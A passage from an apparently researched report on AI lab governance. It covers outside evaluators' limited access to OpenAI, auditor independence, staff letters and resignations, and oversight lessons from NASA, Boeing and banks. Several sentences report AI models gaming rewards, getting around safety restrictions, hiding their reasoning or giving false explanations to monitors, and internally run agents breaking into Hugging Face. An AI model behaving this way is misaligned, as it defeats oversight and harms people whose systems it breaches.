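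OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. The rule on conversations is stricter, because Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if a researcher told Apollo that her manager ignored a warning and OpenAI did not confirm it, Apollo would need independent evidence, such as an email or a test log, to report it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

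### Less access than an employee has

Critics mostly welcomed the pilot but said it did not keep Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo's staff may speak freely only with people OpenAI has approved, and must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them, according to an NPR report carried by HeadTopics, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. An employee without that approval who wanted to complain to Apollo about her managers would therefore have to let OpenAI know they were talking.

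None of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack. Von Arx compared this to being an employee who may discuss company business only with approved colleagues. Staff are likely to record an objection on Slack long before it appears in an official document, if it ever does. The complaints about GPT-4o's rushed tests in 2024 reached the public through anonymous sources. An evaluator who could search internal messages might have found those complaints before the launch.

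The questions are also narrow. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's study was "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October, which would have surveyed misalignment broadly. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reports that METR had also argued that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying the same questions would have. Mowshowitz's main complaint is that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Transluce's planned second study comes closest, because OpenAI intends to tell Transluce how test results inform release decisions.

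Some of the strongest criticism came from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, apparently over how they shared information with outside collaborators. All three had been closely involved with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. One, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the investigators. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Another, Mikita Balesni, recalled outside auditors bargaining for small improvements in access during his last week. The three have reason to be angry with OpenAI, but the published terms support their main point. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may make other employees more hesitant to help an evaluator.

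OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that evaluators can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. The first point is fair for embedded evaluation specifically, though by November 2025 METR had helped to write AEF-1, a standard on the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations in general (METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025)). OpenAI also has good reasons for some limits. Evaluators with wide access could leak trade secrets or give an attacker another way in, and even ordinary employees cannot open every file.

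These reasons justify restricting access to model weights better than they justify letting the company approve interviewees. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessments "protect against blind spots". Evaluators are less likely to find a blind spot if the company decides in advance where they may look and whom they may interview.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

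The best experiment on this problem concerned air and water pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report them to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high emissions risked losing the client.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different system, run with the regulator. The researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One group kept the old rules, while in the other the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Technicians repeated some of these auditors' measurements, and in the second year the auditors earned more for accurate readings. The researchers also took their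 own measurements at factories in both groups to check the audits against.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when 59% did. Many readings fell suspiciously just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Those who worked under both systems at the same time were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from hiring more honest people. Factories under the new rules also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (about a fifth of the typical variation between factories), and the worst polluters cut the most.

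This is strong evidence against letting a company choose and pay the people who inspect it. METR avoids the payment problem by relying on donations, but Anthropic and OpenAI still decide whether to invite it and what it may study. On METR's website, the only model evaluations listed as having no company involvement are of DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download. Closed models require the developer's permission, and a developer that dislikes a report can refuse next time. Goodfire has a different conflict of interest. OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion, according to a report cited by Mowshowitz, and Goodfire turned the offer down. Its refusal suggests some independence, but criticising a possible buyer is still awkward.

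An AI version of the Gujarat system might require every developer to pay a fee into a public fund and let a regulator assign the evaluators. A second team could repeat a sample of the evaluators' tests. Proposals to make evaluators compulsory would fit this design only if they also stopped developers from choosing their evaluators and paying them directly.

The comparison with pollution audits is weakest on measurement. A technician can check whether an auditor lied by measuring a chimney's smoke again. Nobody has an equivalent instrument for a model's hidden intentions, and two honest teams could reach different conclusions from the same transcripts. Paying evaluators for agreeing with a second team might therefore reward them for cautious conclusions. Random assignment would also work badly with so few evaluators. Goodfire specialises in the inner workings of models and Transluce is examining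 tests, so a team could be assigned work it does poorly.

The factories also faced a regulator that could fine them or shut them down, so they had a reason to clean up once auditors began reporting honestly. OpenAI and Anthropic face no comparable penalty for a bad evaluation unless it reveals a breach of some other rule. Duflo and colleagues also changed several things at once, so it is unclear from their experiment whether random assignment, central payment or repeated measurements had the largest effect. A reform that adopted only one of them might achieve much less.

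### Grading companies from outside

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, compares developers without having inside access to them. For its AI Safety Index, staff collect public documents and send the companies a questionnaire, and a panel of independent experts then awards grades. The December 2025 edition covered eight companies and used 35 indicators in six areas, one of which was governance and accountability. Anthropic and OpenAI each received C+ overall, Google DeepMind received C, and the other five received D or lower.

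The governance grades reflect factors such as a company's legal structure and whistleblowing policy. In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic received the highest governance grade, and OpenAI was the only one of seven companies that had published its whistleblowing policy in full. Publication helps staff, who can read what the company has promised them. But readers can't tell from a published policy whether staff dare to use it, and a company that answers the questionnaire carefully may score better than one that treats its researchers equally well but discloses less.

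The institute chooses the indicators and the panel, and it has called for a pause in developing the most powerful systems, so a developer might reasonably question its neutrality. A larger problem is that the panel sees mostly what companies choose to show it. Experts grading Anthropic on its public risk report of August 2026 would have read that AI had not yet doubled the pace of research, but they could not have known about the private estimate of a speedup just below twofold.

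## Surveys, letters and resignations: what staff think and what their pressure achieves

Only a company's staff know whether they would dare to use its whistleblowing policy. Academics have surveyed and interviewed technology workers about raising concerns. Since 2024, staff at frontier developers have also signed open letters, resigned publicly and talked to journalists, so there is now some evidence of what their pressure can change.

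### What experts wanted in 2023

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) is a survey of what specialists think companies trying to build artificial general intelligence should do. Of the 92 specialists invited, 51 replied in April and May 2023, about half of them from such companies. They rated 50 practices from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and all but one had majority support. The table gives some of the average ratings.

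| Practice | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Test models for dangerous capabilities | 1.9 |
| Have outsiders audit models | 1.8 |
| Check research for possible harms before publishing it | 1.7 |
| Pause development if a model shows dangerous capabilities | 1.6 |
| Appoint a chief risk officer | 1.4 |
| Set up a risk committee of the board | 1.4 |
| Have an internal audit team | 1.3 |
| Treat internal deployment like release | 1.0 |
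| Tell a government before deployment | 0.9 |
| Tell other developers before deployment | 0.4 |

Respondents agreed most strongly on ways of finding dangers, and were a little less keen on creating posts and committees to manage them. Company staff rated pausing at 1.4 and everyone else rated it at 1.9, but the groups were so small that the difference could be due to chance. Across the whole list, company staff were more favourable than academics (1.54 against 1.16), so the people closest to the technology were not resisting controls on it.

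Schuett and colleagues suspected that agreement was high partly because the statements were abstract. An expert can support having a chief risk officer without deciding whether that officer should be able to overrule the chief executive. They also tended to invite people they already knew.

Some of the results are now out of date. In 2023 the team found no public sign that developers had board risk committees, but OpenAI and Anthropic both now have a board committee for safety. The low rating for internal deployment is probably the most dated, because it came three years before agents that OpenAI was running internally broke into Hugging Face.

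### What stops a warning from working

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) is based on interviews with 25 people, most of whom had worked on making technology companies' AI products fairer or more responsible. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, but many declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. Participants generally found their colleagues friendly but had no authority to require changes, so they relied on persuasion.

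Three things got in their way. Product managers controlled time and money and resisted advice that would delay a launch. Companies rewarded staff for improving measures such as revenue or monthly users, while the benefits of ethical work were hard to measure. One intern had to show that leaving a harmful feature alone would cost the company more than restricting it, and he never saw anyone manage this. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the working relationships that staff needed to persuade colleagues, and the same intern had three bosses in three months.

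Raising a concern was therefore personally risky. One man who had started his company's ethics work left because he expected to be the one who found a serious fault just before a launch, with nothing to protect him. People had more success when they got involved early in a project or presented an ethical problem as a fault in the product.

*It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) covers software engineers more widely. The team received 115 survey responses between May and August 2022 and interviewed 21 of the respondents. All were volunteers, so the study cannot show how common ethical concerns are, but it shows that outcomes varied with what engineers asked for. When one engineer reported a bug in safety software for cranes, his company investigated at once. Another, at a payday lender, objected to payday lending itself but saw no point in saying so, because the founders would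 just have let him leave.

The same difference should apply at a frontier developer, where researchers who ask for another week of tests are asking for a better product, but a request not to train the next model asks the company to stop its main business.

Neither study focused on people who test for catastrophic risks, and Widder and colleagues ran their survey before ChatGPT existed. But launch dates and metrics also hindered safety work at OpenAI, which rushed GPT-4o's safety tests in 2024 and released an update in 2025 that made the model flatter users. The company has also dissolved several safety teams, and in 2026 it dismissed three safety researchers, apparently over how they shared information with outsiders.

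Newer surveys add little about frontier developers so far. Researchers in Oslo found that over half of 421 software developers polled in 2024 regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, according to IT Brew (2026). AIWI, a non-profit that campaigns to protect AI employees, has designed an anonymous survey with Coventry University for staff at six frontier developers. The survey covers what stops people from speaking up and how their companies handle concerns, and AIWI plans to publish a report. Respondents need not name their employer, which protects them but will make it hard to compare companies.

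### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused risked losing vested equity (shares or similar rights they had already earned), which for many employees was most of their wealth. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left because he doubted that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign. He expected to lose equity that he said made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

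Altman apologised within a day. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the clause. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI wide power over former employees' equity. Within a week of the first report, the company had told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity and had released most of them from the promise.

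This is the clearest success for pressure by staff at a frontier developer, but the demand was unusually easy to meet. Dropping the clause delayed no product and cost almost nothing, and keeping it would have hurt recruitment. OpenAI may never have taken back any equity, but the threat could still deter employees from speaking because they could not know that it would never be carried out.

### Two letters

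In June 2024 thirteen people, most of them current or former OpenAI employees, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six signed anonymously, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton endorsed the letter, according to The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough*. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protection covers illegal conduct, but many of the dangers that worried them did not involve breaking the law. They asked companies to give up non-disparagement agreements, accept open criticism, let staff report risks anonymously to directors, regulators and independent experts, and protect employees who went public after other routes had failed.

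OpenAI withdrew its exit terms before the letter appeared, so the letter cannot have caused that, but it may have contributed to later changes. OpenAI has a public policy on raising concerns, with a version dated October 2024, while other developers told the Future of Life Institute in late 2025 that they kept theirs private (*Indicator Whistleblowing policies*, 2025). California has since partly met the letter's request for anonymous reporting, but not its request for protection when staff go public.

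The July 2026 letter, "Pacing the Frontier", had about a hundred times as many signatories. A copy of the list made on 28 July has 1,134 entries, some of them anonymous, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). The total later reached 1,386, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026). Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and Google's vice president for AI safety. They signed as employees, so their signatures did not commit their companies.

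The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that they wanted only the option of a pause.

Support from executives made it safer to sign. Fewer than a quarter of the July signatories were anonymous, compared with almost half in 2024. Executive support also made the letter weaker as pressure on management, because staff were asking somebody else for something their bosses wanted too. The letter is better evidence of what people at these companies believe, though it cannot show what share of all staff agree.

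Fortune (2026) described pauses in training at OpenAI and Anthropic as partly a response to the growing concern among researchers that led to the letter. But the Hugging Face breach happened the same month, so OpenAI would probably have stopped some work even without the letter.

### A resignation seen by 100 million people

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after working on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then briefly at Anthropic. He wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, Huamani (2026) reported in *Gambling with our lives*.

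Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that Anthropic's safety efforts were sincere, but that no company could develop such systems responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown, InfoCom reported. In an interview for *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He expected that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". His resignation is therefore evidence that an insider distrusted the incentives, not that management had overruled its experts.

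Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (Stanciuc 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). His figure is a personal estimate, like Christiano's. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, a typical machine learning researcher gave a 10% chance, with no ten-year limit, that loss of control over advanced AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe.

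The resignation's effect on politics is easier to see than its effect on the companies. The day after Coxon resigned, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Sanders may already have been planning the bill, since senators rarely draft one in a day, but he could now cite an insider. Four days after the resignation, Amodei called for a slower pace across the industry. However, Anthropic had said before Coxon left that it would put safety ahead of speed when the two conflicted, and nobody has shown that he changed its plans. Coxon acknowledged that his departure would not slow the race, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*.

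### Fears about models nobody outside has seen

On 24 November, Axios reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful unreleased models, citing more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. These people's first worry was reinforcement learning, because more capable models were finding better ways to cheat for rewards, including by getting around safety restrictions. They also said that some models hid their reasoning or gave false explanations that satisfied the people monitoring them, so researchers were losing one of their main ways of checking a model.

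Some staff thought the problems could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models, according to Business Today's *Stop training new models*. A middle option was to keep future frontier models for internal use, but researchers warned that this was also risky. According to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are*, several employees thought their executives had become "out of touch" with the dangers and might put profit first.

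Two dozen sources are stronger evidence than one disgruntled employee, but they are a small part of either company's workforce, and people who are worried have more reason to talk to a journalist. Readers also cannot check claims about models that only the companies can test. Neither company rejected the concerns outright. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that might slow releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it was willing to hold models back even when doing so hurt the company.

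Both companies were describing measures they had already taken. OpenAI had written on 18 November that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training, and Anthropic pointed to its delay in pretraining. Six days after the report, Amodei announced that Anthropic was holding back the general release of new frontier models. This resembles the middle option that staff had discussed, but his stated reason was weak safeguards against misuse by customers. The employees mainly feared that the company could not control the models, and a model can escape control without being released to customers.

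IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* reports that US Representative Greg Casar wanted the public to hear directly from the employees, and that Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to wait until the following year. Public testimony would let lawmakers question the staff about particular models, which anonymous quotations do not allow.

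### Where staff get their leverage, and how they lose it

Skilled workers' simplest source of leverage is that they are hard to replace. *Global Software Engineering in the Age of GitHub and Zoom* (2021) says technology workers have power because they are "a scarce and valuable asset". *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) documents 150 collective actions by such workers and argues that they can counterbalance the pursuit of profit. In 2023, a threat by OpenAI's staff to leave for Microsoft helped force the directors to take Altman back.

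If carried out, that threat would have left the company with almost no staff. Safety researchers are a far smaller group. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026) suggested that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. Each is hard to replace because there are so few, but a company can keep training models for some time after they leave. A walkout by the people who run the training would stop work sooner.

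Staff also have inside knowledge, and some have reputations that lend weight to their warnings. Hubinger's reply to Coxon was news because of his job. But confidentiality limits how far staff can use what they know. A researcher can say she is frightened without breaking an agreement, but the test result that frightened her may be a trade secret. The public then hears mostly about fear and probabilities, which executives can answer more easily than a test result.

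Equity gives staff a reason to stay quiet even without a clause like OpenAI's. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and would have received his first shares after six. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's valuation. He kept equity in OpenAI, a rival, but he attacked both companies, so it is hard to see how he would profit. A colleague with several years of shares would give up less by leaving, because she keeps what has vested, but she would lose more if her warning lowered the share price.

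Anthropic's flotation changes this in two ways. A researcher who can sell her shares no longer needs the company to do well, and some engineers in Widder and colleagues' study found it easier to object or quit because they had savings. Until she sells, though, she can see every day how much bad news reduces the value of her shares and her colleagues' shares. Flotation may therefore make established staff more independent but do little for new staff still waiting for their shares.

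Some employees have no such cushion. One engineer told Widder and colleagues that Indians on American H-1B work visas who lose a job often have to find another very quickly or leave the country. Another feared bad references. These pressures don't depend on how good an employee's evidence is, so the people a company could most easily hurt may be the least likely to speak up.

Departures also change who is left. If 5 of the 20 people on a safety team are deeply worried and 4 of those 5 resign, the share of deeply worried people falls from 25% to about 6%, even if nobody has changed their mind. Management can then truthfully report that most of its safety staff are comfortable with its plans. By June 2025, Axios had counted at least ten people who had left leading AI companies over such fears, according to Holod's *СМИ* (2025). They were a small share of the companies' total staff, but some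 had been senior managers.

### Who decides what researchers may publish

Researchers can publish a paper to warn other developers and the public without resigning or leaking, but they normally need their company's permission. Nearly all the experts in Schuett and colleagues' survey wanted companies to check research for possible harms before publishing it. The managers who do these checks can also hold back a paper because it embarrasses the company, as Gebru believed Google had done in 2020.

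*On closed-door AI safety research* collects accounts from current and former staff. Calvin French-Owen, who had worked at OpenAI, wrote in 2025 that most of its safety work was unpublished. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher there, said he had met resistance to research that drew attention to extreme risks. Leo Gao, who still worked there, said that most such research was published, though he thought he might be better than others at ignoring pressure. A former policy researcher found it much harder to publish work that described a problem without offering a solution. Such a preference would hold back findings about problems that nobody yet knows how to solve, which are the findings outsiders most need.

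The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that "strategic" papers on generative AI faced a six-month embargo at Google DeepMind, and that authors had to convince several colleagues before publishing. Former researchers said the company had become wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than rivals'. Two Anthropic researchers described more freedom. One said the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, but that it did not publish everything. These accounts come from a handful of people, and the post is partly speculative about the companies' motives.

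Some secrecy is justified. Instructions for defeating a released model's safeguards would help criminals, and a method for understanding models might also help a competitor build stronger ones. Publishing early results can cause a false alarm. Many studies probably stay private because writing a good paper takes weeks. But a company can also gain by keeping a safety technique to itself, since customers pay for reliable models, or by hiding one it considers too expensive to use. Researchers found that makers of self-driving cars similarly treated crash data as a competitive advantage.

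How publication review affects experts' influence depends partly on what happens when a reviewer doesn't respond. If a paper stays private until every reviewer agrees, a busy or reluctant manager can stop it by doing nothing. A company could instead let safety papers go out after 30 days unless a reviewer named a specific danger in writing. Outside auditors could read the papers that reviewers blocked and report how many were blocked for commercial reasons. Neither change would require a company to publish anything dangerous, although reviewers could still call a paper dangerous when it was only embarrassing.

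### Staying or leaving

The best argument for staying is that somebody has to do the safety work. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after people inside the company tested whether it exceeded its instructions. If the most careful researchers had left, others might have run easier tests or accepted worse results. Someone who stays can also see the next model and explain what is wrong with it. Employees can also refuse to do unsafe work, and they lose that leverage when they leave. In Widder and colleagues' study, an engineer on hospital software refused to rush out an update that put patients at risk and told his manager to discipline or fire him, and the manager reconsidered.

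Hubinger's example shows that an employee can stay at a company while saying publicly that it has no adequate plan. But he is senior, and his chief executive says similar things. A junior researcher at a company whose leaders disagree might not be as free to speak.

Many of Coxon's colleagues say they stay because others would build the technology less responsibly if they stopped. In his argument for leaving, Coxon wrote that accepting such a race should require extraordinary confidence that no better course exists, according to Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*. If everyone at every company reasons as these colleagues do, they all keep working on something they consider reckless, and nobody finds out whether the others would have agreed to slow down. Leaving made Coxon more believable because he had given up money to do it.

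Resignations have rarely changed the decisions that caused them. After Leike and Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024, the company disbanded their team. One of Widder and colleagues' respondents quit over a project, and the company hired somebody else to finish it. The exceptions involved people who were essential to the work. One contractor heard that his client had cancelled a project after he resigned, and another developer thought the remaining staff could not have finished his project without him.

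Whether someone should resign also depends on their job, which the public argument about Coxon tended to overlook. He worked on pretraining, so his departure slightly reduced the effort going into making models more capable. When a safety researcher resigns, the company loses some of its ability to find dangers and may train its next model just as quickly. Someone who believes AI is advancing too fast therefore has a stronger reason to leave a pretraining job than a safety job.

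Staff can also threaten to leave together. An engineer told Widder and colleagues that management takes an ultimatum more seriously when it might lose many people at once. Coxon urged researchers to use the moment to demand different conditions. The July letter, with 1,386 signatories, including many who build the models, showed that there were enough worried people to try. The signatories did not threaten to leave. To do so, they would have to agree on what the company must do to keep them, and the employees who spoke to Axios disagreed about whether the next model should be trained at all.

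## Evidence from spaceflight, aviation, banking and medicine

Safety staff at AI companies have had to rely mostly on persuasion and the threat of leaving. Some older industries give technical experts formal power to hold up a launch, a product or an experiment. Accident inquiries and statistical studies record how those experts have used it.

### Challenger: a veto that managers gave away

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for NASA's space shuttle, advised against launching Challenger the next morning. NASA launched it anyway. A seal in one of the boosters failed, and the seven astronauts died. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, often called the Rogers Commission, questioned most of the people involved, so the dispute is known almost hour by hour.

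The seals were rubber O-rings in the joints of each booster, and the engineers feared that cold would make them too stiff to seal the joints in time. On the coldest previous launch, with the O-rings at 53°F (12°C), hot gas had leaked past some of them. The forecast for Challenger's launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, recommended waiting until the O-rings reached 53°F, and the company's booster manager supported him.

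At that point the engineers had something close to a veto. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at NASA's Marshall centre, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's managers then asked for five minutes to talk privately, and the discussion lasted about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept objecting, and by Boisjoly's account no engineer spoke in favour of launching. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers then reversed the advice, and NASA asked for the new recommendation in writing.

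Lund testified that Thiokol normally had to show NASA that it was ready to fly. That night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and nobody could. NASA had asked Boisjoly to put numbers on his concern, but he didn't have the data he needed, which he had been trying to get since October. Gas had also leaked past the seals on a flight at 75°F, which weakened the case that cold was to blame. The testers who thought a version of GPT-4o felt slightly off were in a similar position in 2025.

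NASA's senior officials did not hear about the objections because a project manager at Marshall decided not to pass them on once Thiokol had changed its advice. The launch director told the commission that he would not have launched if he had known. An earlier safeguard had failed in a similar way. In July 1985 Marshall's booster manager restricted further launches because of damage to the seals. He then waived his own restriction for six flights in a row, and the officials above him did not know about the restriction or the waivers.

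The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had overruled their engineers to please a major customer. According to NASA's *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall centre, this interpretation has dominated discussion of the accident. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued instead that engineers and managers had together come to accept a little more seal damage after each successful flight, much like the drift Rasmussen described. The testimony partly supports her, since Boisjoly himself had explained why it was acceptable to keep flying in normal temperatures. Officials who say they would have stopped the launch also had a strong incentive to say so after seven deaths.

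If Vaughan is right, a stronger veto on the last night would have helped, but it would have come late. The engineers needed someone to treat the damage as a problem a year earlier, when they still had time to collect the data.

### Columbia and an authority without a schedule

The Rogers Commission recommended a NASA safety office with direct authority and its own staff. NASA created the office in 1986 but did not give it that authority, and programmes across the agency still funded the safety staff who checked them. In 1990 government auditors proposed central funding, but NASA did not adopt it.

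In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam hit the shuttle Columbia's wing during launch. The shuttle broke up on its return 16 days later, killing all seven astronauts. Engineers had asked for pictures of the wing while Columbia was in orbit, but managers refused. The engineers then had to prove that the wing was dangerously damaged without the pictures that could have shown it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) recognised that this reversed the usual burden of proof, which is to show that a flight is safe. It also describes how the engineers' 40-minute briefing on the damage shrank to three minutes when it reached the managers in charge of the mission. Safety staff attended the meetings and said very little.

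The board traced this silence to how NASA had organised the shuttle programme. The same managers controlled the schedule, the budget, the safety rules and the exceptions to those rules. The shuttle had 4,222 items whose failure could destroy it and kill the crew, and managers had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins", said Stephen Turcotte, a member of the board, as the aviation reporter Graham Warwick recorded.

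The board proposed a separate engineering authority, funded directly by headquarters, with no responsibility for schedule or cost. Only this authority could grant waivers. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies, run its own hazard analyses and independently confirm that each shuttle was ready to launch. These powers cover many small decisions as well as the final one. Under such a system, the booster manager could not have waived his own restriction in 1985 or left the damaged seals out of the anomaly records.

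Part of the board's evidence came from organisations it chose for their good safety records. The US Navy had run nuclear reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Its reactor programme separates technical authority from programme management, its director serves for at least eight years, and its leaders ask for minority opinions. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that independently checks rockets for the US Air Force, reported that 2.9% of those launches failed, compared with 14.6% of commercial ones, though the Air Force and commercial companies may have used different rockets. The board did not look for organisations that had an independent authority and still suffered accidents.

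NASA found the proposal hard to carry out. SpaceNews reported that Sean O'Keefe, the agency's administrator, called it one of the board's most difficult recommendations when he appointed a retired admiral to set up the authority. According to Government Executive's *Risky Business* (2005), fully carrying it out was still the biggest challenge for Rex Geveden, NASA's chief engineer. By then, though, even the least influential employee could reach him with no more than two complaints.

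The original version was a network of specialists from across the agency who held their authority separately from their ordinary managers. After the first shuttle flight following the accident, a new administrator moved the authority into NASA's existing engineering departments. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* lists three kinds of technical authority (engineering, safety, and health and medical) and presents them as carrying out the board's recommendation. The people who hold the authority are funded independently of the projects and report up to the director of their NASA centre. A safety specialist paid by a project can support the process but does not hold the authority. This rule directly addresses the weakness that auditors found in 1990. A NASA review in 2018 left the structure unchanged.

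NASA's technical authority lasted, but the shuttle's later safety record provides almost no evidence about whether it reduced the danger. The shuttle flew 22 more times after Columbia, until 2011, without losing a crew. It had lost two crews in its first 113 flights. If the risk had stayed the same, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would still have been (111/113)^22, or about 68%. NASA also redesigned the fuel tank and began inspecting shuttles in orbit, so even a longer safe record could not be credited to the authority alone.

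NASA had no shareholders, but it put the shuttle's schedule ahead of its engineers' doubts twice in 17 years. Removing the profit motive from an AI company would therefore not be enough to protect its safety staff from being overruled.

### Boeing's representatives of the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new aircraft before airlines can use it, but it lets selected Boeing employees, called authorised representatives, check designs on its behalf. These employees remain on Boeing's payroll. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. One crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

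Boeing surveyed its representatives in November 2016, at the height of the work to certify the aircraft. A whistleblower gave the results to Congress, and the House Transportation Committee published the main findings in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). More than 520 people took part. Of the representatives who responded, 39% believed they had experienced undue pressure, 80% of them more than once. They mentioned heavy workloads, schedules and the confusion of working for Boeing and the FAA at the same time.

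Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told Congress that 97% of the employees surveyed understood how to report undue pressure. A company can teach nearly all its employees how to report pressure and still put pressure on two-fifths of the people who check its work. The survey does not show how often the pressure changed a technical decision, and some respondents may have counted an ordinary argument with a manager. But Boeing collected the answers for its own use, before any crash, so neither hindsight nor a lawsuit can have influenced them.

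The committee also found that some representatives had not told the FAA important facts about the aircraft, according to the trade site AirInsight. FAA managers had also overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", the committee found, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020). Democratic staff wrote the report, and Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the certification had followed the rules. After the crashes, the FAA sent Boeing two letters of investigation about possible pressure on its representatives, in June 2019 and March 2020, according to Claims Journal (2020).

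In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that built the 737 MAX, wrote to the head of the 737 programme that exhausted workers were skipping established procedures, and recommended temporarily stopping the production line. Boeing was then raising output from 47 to 52 aircraft a month. Pierson got a meeting five weeks later. He said the Navy, in which he had served, would stop work in such conditions, and by his account his boss replied, "The military is not a profit-making organization." He retired that summer. After the first crash he wrote to the chief executive and then to every director. None of the directors answered, and the second crash came less than three weeks after his letter to them.

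The committee found no evidence that the production problems Pierson described contributed to either crash, so the crashes did not prove him right. Both involved flight-control software that he had known nothing about and that relied on a single sensor. Stopping the line might have prevented some other accident, or none. His case is better evidence about communication, because a well-qualified manager took his concerns to every level of the company up to its directors and production did not slow.

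An AI company that let its own staff certify models for a government would be copying Boeing's arrangement. Those staff would have legal duties to the public, but the company would control their pay, workload and promotion.

### Do stronger risk officers make banks safer?

Many banks employ a chief risk officer, an executive who monitors how much the bank could lose and can challenge the people who make its loans and trades. Because there are many banks, researchers can compare those with strong risk officers to those with weak ones.

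Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied just over 70 of the largest listed American banking groups from 1995 to 2010. They built an index of each bank's risk controls from facts about its risk officer and its directors' risk committee. The facts about the risk officer were whether the bank had one, whether that person was a senior executive, whether they were among the bank's five best-paid, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The facts about the committee included its members' banking experience and how often it met. Ellul and Yerramilli measured each bank's risk by the average fall in its share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year.

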